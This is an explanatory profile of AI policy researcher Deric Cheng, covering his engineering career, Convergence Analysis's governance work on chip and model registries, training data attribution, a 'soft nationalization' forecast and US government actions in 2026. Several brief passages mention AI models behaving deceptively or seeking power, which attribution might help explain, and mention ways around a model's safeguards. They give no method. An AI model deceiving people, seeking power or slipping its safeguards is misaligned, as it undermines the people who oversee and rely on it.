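# Deric Cheng: from software engineering to AI governance research at Convergence Analysis and the Windfall Trust

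## Education, engineering career and the move to Convergence Analysis

Deric Cheng is an AI policy researcher and former software engineer. He is Director of Research at the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that helps governments prepare for the economic effects of AI. He also leads the AGI Social Contract, a group of experts who write about how people could stay economically secure after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.

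Cheng was a software engineer before he led research on AI governance at Convergence Analysis, a small nonprofit think tank. AI governance refers to the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI, and to the study of them. Most public information about his career comes from short biographies that he wrote or approved. They agree on the main facts but emphasize different parts of his work.

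### Princeton, Google and Alchemy

Cheng graduated from Princeton University with a B.S. in computer science, according to his biography in *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024), a survey of AI law that he wrote with McKernon at Convergence. The Org, a website that collects staff profiles, dates his studies to 2011–2015. It also lists technical jobs at the education-software company Edmodo, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the health-technology company Verily Life Sciences. Cheng leaves these jobs out of his own biographies. According to the profile, he designed Android apps at Verily that tracked the tremor of people with Parkinson's disease. The profile deserves less trust than Cheng's own biographies because it has no named author and gives a different degree, a Bachelor of Engineering.

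Cheng worked at Google's Interaction Lab from 2015 to 2018. He describes the job as rapid prototyping, which means quickly building rough working versions of features to test whether they belong in a product. He led software and user-experience explorations for a successor to Google Glass, the company's head-worn display. According to his 2024 biography, he also led the engineering and design of the first real-time translation feature for Pixel Buds, Google's wireless earbuds. His current biography does not mention the earbuds, but lists the translation and "augmented memory" features of the Android XR glasses as projects he prototyped. Google announced Android XR, its operating system for headsets and smart glasses, in December 2024, about six years after Cheng left, so he worked on early experiments rather than the finished product.

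He then became the fifth software engineer at Alchemy, a startup that supplies infrastructure to blockchain developers. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Ethereum, the blockchain most closely tied to Alchemy's business, can also run programs called smart contracts. Applications on Ethereum constantly read from and write to the ledger, and Alchemy runs the systems for this so that developers do not have to. Cheng's biographies have given the company's value as $10.2 billion since at least May 2024. He led several projects at Alchemy and, according to his profile on The Org, moved between programming, technical project management and developer relations, which means helping outside programmers use a company's tools.

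Cheng singles out web3.university, a free-standing teaching site ("Web3" is the industry's name for internet services that run on blockchains). In *Announcing Web3 University* (2021), he argued that a working programmer new to the field and learning in the evenings had to piece together a picture of it alone, from hundreds of tutorials of uneven quality, most of them new and untested. The site would gather the best of these in one place, without favoring any one blockchain, and take a learner from a first smart contract to a complete application. Cheng thought most of the audience was still to come, reckoning that 90 percent of future blockchain developers had yet to join the field. Launch partners included the investment firms a16z and Pantera Capital, the digital-collectibles marketplace OpenSea and a smaller teaching company, ChainShot. He hoped that the educators who supplied the lessons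 would eventually own and run the site.

Education was part of Alchemy's business strategy as well as Cheng's project. The company bought ChainShot in August 2022, and CoinDesk's *Alchemy Acquires Web3 Educational Platform ChainShot to Onboard Developers* (2022) reported that Alchemy had been adding to its teaching resources for several months. Cheng says the site has enrolled more than 200,000 students, but he does not say how many finished a course.

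### The change of field

The public record does not explain why Cheng left blockchain for AI. His biographies move directly from Alchemy to Convergence without dating the change. The notes to the Future of Life Institute's roughly hour-long podcast interview, *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)* (2026), cover his views on jobs, taxes and inequality but not how he came to them.

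According to The Org's profile, Cheng was preparing Convergence's public launch "for early 2024", so he must have joined before then, most likely in 2023, when the organization was putting together a new team. His earliest post about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, is the launch announcement, which he wrote with one of Convergence's founders.

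### Convergence Analysis and its launch

*Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) traces the organization to a collaboration that David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain began in 2017. The two worked on strategy for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization could not recover. Until 2021 they worked with changing collaborators, published some of their findings on the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong, and advised groups such as the investment firm Lionheart Ventures. Between 2021 and 2023 they laid the groundwork for a proper institution and hired a larger staff. By the public launch on March 7, 2024, the team had ten members, with backgrounds ranging from computer hardware and mathematics to ethics and philosophy.

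The new mission was to work out how humanity could have a "safe and flourishing future" once there is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The concept overlaps with AGI, but it is defined by AI's effects on the world rather than by what a system can do. In another post that March, Convergence's researchers argued that transformative AI was the better milestone for their purposes because it emphasized the effects on society and already had a settled meaning in the literature.

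The announcement set out three programs. The scenario research program, which Convergence later renamed AI Clarity, was to describe the different courses AI development might take. Scenario planners combine the few most important factors into several possible futures and ask how a given strategy would fare in each, whereas forecasters usually estimate how likely an event is or when it will happen. Convergence wanted to find strategies that would reduce existential risk across all plausible futures, and its researchers began with futures in which transformative AI arrives in less than 15 years.

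The governance program, which became Cheng's, started from a more practical problem. Experts and campaigners had made dozens of public calls for particular AI policies, but for many of these nobody had worked out whether the policy was feasible, whether it would reduce the risk, and what harm it might do. Kristoffersson and Cheng complained that a policymaker or chief executive had to get through "dozens of scattered resources over many weeks" to reach an informed view, and that people who had read different things ended up talking past one another. Cheng had made a very similar complaint about blockchain tutorials in 2021. The program's remedy, a broad primer for newcomers followed by detailed reports on single proposals, also resembled the one he had tried then.

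The third program, AI Awareness, was aimed at the general public. Christopher DiCarlo, a senior researcher at Convergence, ran most of it. He hosted the podcast *All Thinks Considered* and wrote *Building a God*, a book for general readers, published in January 2025.

Convergence was small for such a broad agenda. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, lists a 2024 budget of $950,000, including $768,000 for staff, and nine team members at the end of that year, based in Britain, the United States, Canada and Portugal. The money came from individual donors and from funders concerned with existential risk, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which later interviewed Cheng on its podcast. Convergence raised about $800,000 in 2024, less than its budget, and expected to run out of funds in June 2025 unless it raised more.

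### Cheng's work and titles there

Cheng's first job at Convergence was organizational. The Org lists his early title as "Policy Researcher & Special Projects Lead" and says he designed the core theory of change, managed the launch and developed a research agenda on governance. A theory of change is a step-by-step plan for how an organization's activities should produce the results it wants. Convergence's plan had three elements, matching its three programs: understand the problem, describe concretely what people can do about it, and spread that information widely and precisely. Only The Org credits Cheng with the design, though his name appears next to a founder's on the launch announcement, which is consistent with such a role.

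After the launch, Cheng ran the governance program under several titles. The May 2024 survey lists him as "Governance Research Lead". The heading of his profile on The Org, which appears to be newer than the text below it, gives "Governance Research Program Lead". In an undated profile from his Convergence years, he called himself an "AI Governance Researcher" leading a program to evaluate governance recommendations. He now lists the post as "AI Governance Lead". These titles describe one job, and the differences between them do not suggest a series of promotions.

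The program's launch announcement promised a survey of AI regulation and a report on a possible American registry of AI chips within three months. Both appeared on time, the chip report in April 2024 and the full survey in May. The dated list of Cheng's posts has eight between March 11 and May 28, 2024, most of them chapters of the survey that he released as he went along. He then posted less often. In August 2024 he wrote about soft nationalization, his term for growing government control over AI companies without public ownership, and from early 2025 nearly everything he published was about the economy.

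That interest eventually led Cheng to leave Convergence. In March 2025, Convergence still listed the AGI Social Contract as its largest current project. By December 11, 2025, when the online magazine AI Frontiers published an article by Cheng, he was Director of Research at the Windfall Trust and led the AGI Social Contract there.

### Colleagues

Elliot McKernon was Cheng's closest collaborator in the first months. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of Manchester with research on modular representation theory, a branch of abstract algebra, and had worked since 2020 as a science writer on subjects from particle physics to machine learning. Convergence employed him as a "Writer-Researcher" to make the team's findings readable for different audiences. He and Cheng divided the survey by topic. Cheng's post list on the forum shows McKernon as lead author for the chapters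 on safety evaluations, disclosure rules and open-source AI. Cheng led those on incident reporting, model registries, discrimination, cybersecurity and the overall structure of AI law.

Neither Cheng nor McKernon had a background in law or public policy, judging by their biographies. They wrote the survey as an engineer and a mathematician explaining legislation to newcomers. Cheng's previous career may also have influenced one of its examples. To illustrate how regulators can damage innovation by forcing old rules onto new technology, they chose the American securities regulator's treatment of cryptocurrencies, which was resented in the industry Cheng had just left.

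Justin Bullock, a senior researcher, contributed the policy scholarship. He edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, an academic anthology begun in 2020 and published in October 2024, with 49 chapters by 75 contributors. Bullock edited the survey extensively and co-wrote two later posts, one on tracing an AI model's outputs back to its training data and one on a conference about AI and the economy. He left Convergence at about the same time as Cheng or a little earlier. By April 2025 he was at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), according to the contributor list in Cheng (2025), *Forging A New AGI Social Contract*.

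Kristoffersson also contributed to the governance work. He wrote the launch announcement with Cheng, edited the survey, and shares credit for the post on training data. Shovelain, the other founder, is not listed as an author or editor of the survey.

Two more colleagues, Corin Katzke and Zershaaneh Qureshi, read and edited the survey alongside Bullock and Kristoffersson. Qureshi seems not to have contributed to Cheng's later work, but Katzke co-wrote the soft nationalization report with him. That report concerned the developers of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers had not agreed on a name for these systems, and Cheng and McKernon found "general-purpose AI", "dual-use foundation models" and "generative AI" all used for much the same thing.

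## Surveys of AI law, registry proposals and a report on training data

In 2024, Cheng and his colleagues surveyed the AI law of three governments and examined individual measures in detail: a register of AI chips, a register of AI models, and technical methods for tracing a model's output to the training data behind it.

### The survey of AI law

*2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* covers American, European and Chinese AI law as of May 2024. Cheng and McKernon chose those three governments because nearly all the leading AI companies fall under their jurisdiction. The chapters began as a series of posts, and Cheng and McKernon released the third, on model registries, on March 22, 2024.

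The finished survey has nine chapters, on topics such as model registries, incident reporting, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Each chapter explains its topic, summarizes what the three governments require, and ends with the authors' view of the gaps and of what to expect over the next one to five years. The authors meant people to look up single topics rather than read the whole survey. Convergence Analysis (2024) warned in its announcement that the survey would gradually go out of date.

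A government first has to decide how to sort AI systems, and in the opening chapter Cheng and McKernon describe three main ways. Sorting by application puts a medical system under health law and a résumé filter under discrimination law. This fits existing law well but works badly for a language model that can do both jobs. Sorting by compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, identifies the most capable systems, though better algorithms and data weaken the link between compute and ability. Sorting by risk can draw on either method or on tests for particular dangerous abilities. China uses a fourth method, treating AI models as one kind of "algorithm", alongside the systems that recommend videos or rank search results.

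The United States and the European Union differed most on the next choice, the point of regulation, which is the place in the supply chain where a government applies its rules. According to the survey, American companies held 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US government could slow China's progress by controlling chip exports. It had almost no binding rules on the design or sale of models. The EU applied its binding rules to models and the organizations that offer them, because its main aim was to protect users' rights. Under its AI Act, companies that break the rules face fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide sales.

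Governments also choose between one AI regulator and several, and between horizontal and vertical rules. A single regulator can pool scarce expertise, but it may apply one approach to very different uses and be easier for the industry to capture. Dispersed agencies know their own fields, but each can leave new problems, such as deepfakes, for another to handle. Horizontal rules such as the AI Act cover all uses of AI at once, while vertical rules cover one use at a time, as China's did for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Cheng and McKernon expected China to merge its separate rules into one comprehensive law, as it had done with internet regulation.

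They do not rank these choices, and could hardly have done so in early 2024, when most of the rules were too new to have produced results. They warned that a new president can easily reverse an executive order, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI on January 20, 2025, eight months after the survey appeared. The AI Act remains in force, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

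### A registry of AI chips

In his April 2024 report, *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, Cheng assessed the idea of tracking the chips used for frontier AI, using the governance program's three tests of feasibility, benefit and harm.

In the summary that Convergence Analysis posted, he describes a two-part policy. Manufacturers would register their high-end AI chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Owners would then report each transfer of those chips. The first part looked easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market, so officials would need to deal with only two or three companies. The summary sets no numerical threshold for a "high-end" chip, but American export controls already set one based on processing power and performance density. The registry's most immediate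 purpose was to help enforce those controls.

The registry proposal was weakest on sales between foreign companies. The United States already makes American firms report transfers of some military goods, but Cheng found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The US government could try to require this by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report would lose access to American suppliers, including future chips. Cheng expected allies to object to the reporting requirement as surveillance. He also thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had too little money to enforce a registry without help from Congress. Security features inside the chips could have supplemented the reports, but he thought they would be hard to build and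 could probably be bypassed.

A registry also depends on knowing who the owners really are. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which proposes tightening an exemption for smaller chip orders, argues that smugglers can set up shell companies within hours or days for a few thousand dollars. A registry full of such companies would show little more than where a chip had officially gone. There would also be no transfers to record for chips that a company designs for its own data centers and never sells.

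Later evidence supports Cheng's view of the chip smuggling problem more than his prediction of the response. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, counted six news outlets that had independently found large-scale smuggling, with totals for 2024 ranging from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips. Cheng had thought a chip registry was one of the most likely next steps, but Congress turned instead to checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that chip companies appeared to dislike the idea, but Nvidia later developed the technology, according to Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia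 Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Cheng's concern that technical controls could be bypassed may still prove right, but they attracted more political support than he expected.

The export controls also became less stable. A broad rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists that rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. A year later, a rule in the Federal Register let officials consider some chip exports to China case by case.

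### A registry of AI models

While writing the survey, Convergence's researchers concluded that model registries had been studied too little. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full design for one. McKernon and Cheng wrote it with Gwyn Glasser, a new researcher at Convergence, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They worked with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who had both already joined Hadfield in calling for a national registry. The report is dated September 2024 and came out in October.

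They base their case on comparisons with other industries. American food producers and drug makers register with the Food and Drug Administration. Chemical suppliers in the EU must register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, along with safety data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a register of products that contain nuclear material. Developers of frontier models had almost no comparable duties, so officials depended on whatever the companies chose to tell them. The precedents show that governments can run such registers. They are weaker evidence that a register of frontier models would reduce harm, because regulators know how to test a drug or a chemical but, as McKernon and his co-authors admit, nobody yet had a reliable test of whether a frontier model is safe.

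Under their example thresholds, a developer would have to register any model that met at least one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- the training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words;
- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets);
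- training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or had shown that it could make dangerous work in that field easier. The subjects are nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself.

The authors wanted to exclude every model released before 2024 but include the next generation. By their figures, the data threshold was about six times the largest training set then known, which Meta used for Llama 3.1. They accepted that all these numbers are only indirect measures of ability, and that governments would have to keep updating them because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving every eight or nine months.

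Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public. They would give their legal identity and contact details, the model's size, the compute used in training, the amount and type of training data, and an outline of the model's architecture. They would also state which parts of the model were open to the public, what the model was for, and how they protected it from theft and monitored it for problems after release. The registry would not require any particular safety test, but developers would have to submit the results of the tests they had run. The report is inconsistent about the sources of training data. Its summary lists them among the required facts, while the detailed chapter advises against asking for them at first because developers would resist.

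McKernon and colleagues proposed making customers responsible for most of the enforcement. A business that used a qualifying model would have to check that the developer had registered it, much as American employers must check that a new employee may legally work. Customers such as phone makers and search companies would demand proof of registration before buying, so an unregistered developer would lose sales without any government inspection. Officials could also fine developers a percentage of annual turnover, so that the penalty would matter to large companies without ruining small ones.

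The authors respond to several objections, including the worry that reporting would slow innovation. They say developers would mostly submit facts they already have, confirm them twice a year, and register similar models as one family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the best earlier one by a set margin, such as 20 percent in size. They also rule out licensing, under which a company would need permission to release a model.

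Trade secrets and dangerous information present a harder problem. The proposal would keep the registry confidential, apart from a public page for checking whether a model is on it, and would leave out the location of data centers. It supports these limits with two examples: the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records, and the break-in by a nun and two other pacifists at a site that held 100 tons of enriched uranium. The same examples count against other parts of the design. The registry would hold test results, including successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a thief might find those more useful than a data center's location.

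They also deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for heavy regulation. Yet they list future licensing, limits on who may use the strongest models, and compulsory off switches among its benefits, so a developer who opposed such measures would have good reason to oppose the registry. People who worry about AI risk could object that a company would never have to register a model it used only internally. McKernon and his co-authors acknowledge that a model can do harm before release, but they leave earlier registration for a later stage because it would need much more government capacity.

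### Tracing outputs to training data

Cheng's report on training data attribution (TDA) was more technical. He did the research in June 2024 for the Future of Life Foundation with Bullock, Kristoffersson and Juhan Bae, who had published research on attribution methods. They released a version dated July 2024 and posted it as a preprint in January 2025. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) starts from the question of how a model's answer would change if a given example had not been in its training data.

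The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. This gives the most accurate result, but one such method trains more than 100,000 small networks on different parts of the data, which is not feasible for a large language model. Another method needs less computation and looks for training examples that resemble the model's answer, but similar text did not necessarily cause that answer.

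The authors consider influence functions the most practical compromise. For each training example, one calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the model's error on that example. One does the same for the answer under study. The influence of example *i* on the answer is then roughly

g(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(*i*)

where g stands for a gradient and H, the Hessian, is a table describing how the error curves as the parameters change together. The formula estimates the effect of removing the example without any retraining. It assumes that training settled on a single best set of parameters, which large networks do not do, and it cannot tell whether an example mattered more early in training or late.

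The other difficulty is the amount of computing required. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with billions of parameters needs an approximation. Calculating a gradient for every training example takes about as much computing as the original training. Cheng and colleagues propose doing this once, shrinking each gradient to about 16,000 numbers, and storing the results. Storing the gradients for 60 billion training sequences would take roughly 10¹⁵ numbers, or a petabyte at one byte each, which a large AI company can afford. Each later question then becomes a search for the stored gradients that best match the answer's gradient. Nobody had shown how much accuracy would be lost by shrinking the gradients of a frontier model, and there was no good way to measure the loss at that scale.

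They forecast efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models in two to five years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2029, with smaller specialized models coming first. By mid-2026, public research had not clearly reached that point. *Bergson* (2026), a paper by the developers of an attribution library, reports that many methods still need unrealistic amounts of memory if researchers apply them naively, even to the smaller datasets used to adapt a finished model. AI companies may be further ahead in private.

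Developers could benefit from using attribution themselves to trace a false answer to the examples behind it, remove bad data, and build smaller models that perform as well. The last two benefits may be harder to get than the authors assumed. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next, and attribution's distinctive use is explanation.

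Offering the tool to the public would reveal training data that companies guard from competitors and that may include private or licensed material. It would also help authors and artists find their work in the data. Cheng and his co-authors thought a company might show only the sources it was free to share, or give a book's title instead of its text. They did not expect governments to require public access, partly because disclosure by American companies would help Chinese ones. They saw more promise in giving auditors access, or in using attribution inside a company to pay royalties to the people whose work shaped an answer. Royalties would become attractive if courts ruled that companies need permission to train on copyrighted work.

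They expect attribution to have mixed effects on extreme risks. They think the social benefits, such as fewer false answers, would make little difference, and they consider it clearly harmful that more efficient models would speed up AI development. But attribution might also help researchers understand why a model behaves deceptively or seeks power, by identifying the training examples that encouraged it. They compare its potential with that of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and conclude that in the long run the benefits would probably outweigh the harm. This conclusion is a judgment, since they estimate neither the acceleration nor the gain in safety. It also depends on timing. If dangerous systems arrive before attribution works well on frontier models, the harm from faster development will come before the gain in safety.

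### Influence on policy

In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis claimed that this work had reached several governments. It said the chip report led to a joint registry proposal with researchers from three other think tanks, and that the proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Congressman Michael McCaul. The proposal was then shelved. Convergence also said that the report on the Paris AI summit's consultation cited the model registry work many times, and that the survey was its most widely read publication of the year.

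Convergence's most prominent American claim is that its advice "directly informed" BIS's proposed rule of September 11, 2024 on large AI models. The rule would have required quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on the largest computing clusters, including plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Its main outline did not come from Convergence. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rule carried out President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had already set the 10²⁶ threshold. Convergence may have affected the details, but it does not name any. In the model registry report, its researchers criticized the quarterly schedule as a burden that would add little to safety.

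The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and there is no sign that it took effect. The federal government became more involved with AI companies in other ways in 2026.

Convergence also says that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adopted specific language from its recommendations. The code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. The drafters published it on July 10, 2025, and signing it is voluntary, according to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Convergence does not identify the borrowed language, and the drafters had nearly 430 submissions to draw on for the first version alone. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a standard form for documenting models, which resembles a registry entry. But the AI Act already required developers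 to document a model's architecture and size, so the resemblance does not show that Convergence influenced the code.

New York now has the nearest American counterpart to the model registry. The state has opened registration for large frontier developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York registers companies, whereas Cheng and his co-authors wanted an entry for each model or family of models. The act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a very powerful model could be exempt from them, while the Convergence design would cover that model because of its compute or data. New York also requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Convergence registry would have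 kept nearly everything confidential and left incident reports to a separate system.

The penalties also differ. A first violation in New York carries a fine of at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. McKernon and his co-authors preferred fines that grow with turnover, and doubted that any authority below the national level had the power to enforce a registry.

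## The forecast of growing government control over AI companies

Cheng thought a chip registry was one of many ways the US government might gain influence over AI companies. Cheng and Katzke (2024) described the wider range of these that August in *Soft Nationalization*. They forecast that the government would gradually take more control of the companies building frontier models but would probably not take ownership of them. They did not recommend any of these measures.

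### Why they expected control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke noted that private American companies led the field, and expected them to be among the first to build transformative AI. Such systems would matter for national security because they could run autonomous weapons and make cyberattacks easier and more effective. The US government had treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades, so it would want a say in what these companies built and who could use it. They argued that the government had already begun to assert this control in 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

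Cheng and Katzke thought the same priority would keep the government from slowing AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to slow down too. The government might restrict a particular danger, but by default it would avoid measures that held back American research.

The best-known rival forecast came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the government would bring frontier research into one national project, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. He expected officials to ask by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed such a project, because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would decide the balance of military power. Cheng and Katzke considered this one of many possible futures. They acknowledged in a footnote that Aschenbrenner also allowed for looser arrangements,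 such as defense contracts.

They gave three reasons for doubting that the government would take full ownership. Officials would fear losing the competition that had put American companies ahead. A takeover would also be very difficult in practice, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of their businesses. Nvidia, which made most of the AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. The third reason was that the government could probably get what it wanted through regulation and contracts, at much lower cost. This reason is the most important, because a government that badly wanted ownership might accept the cost and the disruption.

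### The policy levers

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of "policy levers" in four groups: management of the companies, limits on their operations, security, and financial ownership. Each set ranges from ordinary regulation to something close to government control.

One set of rules limits AI development. The mildest would require a company to tell the government about very large training runs or major advances in ability. A stricter rule would require approval before any training run above a certain size. Under a still stricter one, a company would need a regularly renewed license to work on advanced AI at all. In an extreme case, the government could ban training above a threshold, much as it once paused funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

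Another set of controls covers customers. Companies might first have to disclose their main customers, then verify customers' identities as banks do, and then get approval for important contracts. The government could also bar whole categories of foreign users. Under the strictest control, a federal agency would become the only distributor of advanced AI and decide who received it.

The government could also buy shares. A minority stake of 10 to 25 percent would give it some influence, and a "golden share" would give it a veto over major decisions, however little of the company it owned. A majority of the votes would give it effective control while private investors kept the rest, as happened at General Motors in 2009. Finally, it could buy the whole company, for which the precedent is Conrail, a freight railroad formed in 1976. Cheng and Katzke include a complete buyout among the "soft"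 measures, although it is nationalization in the ordinary sense, which they contrasted with those measures.

### Three scenarios

They used three invented scenarios to show how the levers might work together. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, places permanent liaisons in the labs to identify these researchers, and pays for joint research projects that can match the foreign offers.

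The second begins in late 2029, when American intelligence learns that China has made breakthroughs in swarms of autonomous drones. The US government requires the labs to devote substantial resources to military AI, demands security clearances for important staff, and puts its representatives on company boards. It also introduces permits for advanced chips, because existing export controls have failed to stop smuggling.

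In the third, set in 2035, a biotechnology startup's AI for designing vaccines also makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses. The government buys the startup, takes over its staff and intellectual property, and bans similar private research. Even here, it nationalizes only the startup and leaves the large AI developers in private hands.

Cheng and Katzke did not consider any of these scenarios likely. They left open which levers the government would choose, whether each was legal, and what side effects it would have. They promised a fuller report on these questions in the following quarter, but the list of Cheng's forum posts did not include one as of March 2026. Without it, the forecast is hard to prove wrong, since almost any new federal involvement in AI would match one of the thirteen sets. Its more testable claims are that control would grow step by step, that national security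 would drive it, and that the government would stop short of ownership.

### Objections and replies

The strongest objection came from Akash, a LessWrong commenter, who agreed that such scenarios were worth studying but thought the case against full nationalization treated AI as a normal technology. He argued that if the government became very worried about superintelligence, it would get around the legal and economic obstacles and take full ownership or something practically indistinguishable from it.

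The reply distinguished ownership from control. The government might closely control military and cyber uses, and keep the technology from China, while leaving most civilian business alone. In that case, it was unclear what ownership would add. According to the reply, officials would also take perhaps three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers, and would try many of the softer measures in the meantime. This timeline is compatible with Akash's view, since full nationalization could still come at the end.

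Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the term "soft nationalization", since governments regulate most industries without anyone calling it that. One warned that people who would accept some oversight might reject it under that name. The authors agreed that the term did not suit many of the levers, especially monitoring, and said they had struggled to find one name for the whole range.

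Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether informal, unannounced pressure could give the government as much control as full nationalization, and mentioned that OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board. The authors called this a good point, but their list was mainly of formal measures.

### Advice for a Republican administration

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Cheng applied the same reasoning to the incoming government in *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, posted on November 21. He advised people working on AI safety to focus on goals Republicans already shared, such as preventing chip smuggling, protecting AI companies from theft, and keeping AI from helping people make biological or nuclear weapons. He also advised them to talk about specific security threats and benefits to American consumers,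 and to say less about human extinction. He suggested the Department of Defense as a possible ally, because Republicans were less likely to cut its budget than a civilian agency's.

Cheng assumed that the administration would deregulate AI, avoid treaties that restricted American companies, tighten export controls on chips, and build closer military partnerships with AI developers. He thought Elon Musk's influence might make the administration friendlier to safety work. He also expected the government to eventually limit who could use the most powerful models, but said this might take more than four years.

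His expectation of deregulation proved largely accurate through 2025. In February, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings. The administration kept the institute, but in June renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission centered on American innovation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In December, Trump signed an order meant to override or penalize burdensome state AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The prediction about chips was less accurate, because in January 2026 the government opened a path for some sales to China.

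Cheng had added that a demonstration of AI's power in cyberwarfare could quickly change the politics. Something close to that happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability.

### The forecast and the events of 2026

Cheng does not appear to have compared either article with the federal actions that followed, so the comparison here is an outside one.

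An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process for AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. This closely matches the early government access that Cheng and Katzke had listed as a form of oversight, except that they imagined it would be mandatory. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

**Limits on customers.** On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards,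 and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The models returned on July 1.

The legal instrument closely matches the lever of barring categories of foreign users, but its effect was much broader. It also came sooner than Cheng had expected, about a year and a half after he wrote that such limits might not arrive under this administration. It contradicts the assumption that the US government would avoid holding back American AI. Stratfor judged in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the government's moves that month threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

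**Permission to release.** Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely only after the administration approved, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank argues that the action against Anthropic had made the process voluntary "in name only." Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, noted that the government had still not published its framework as of October.

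The 2024 list included licenses for developing AI and for particular uses, but no general permission to release a finished model, the stage at which the government intervened. The secrecy and the reliance on requests are closer to the informal pressure that the LessWrong commenter described than to most of the levers on the list.

Early in 2026, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

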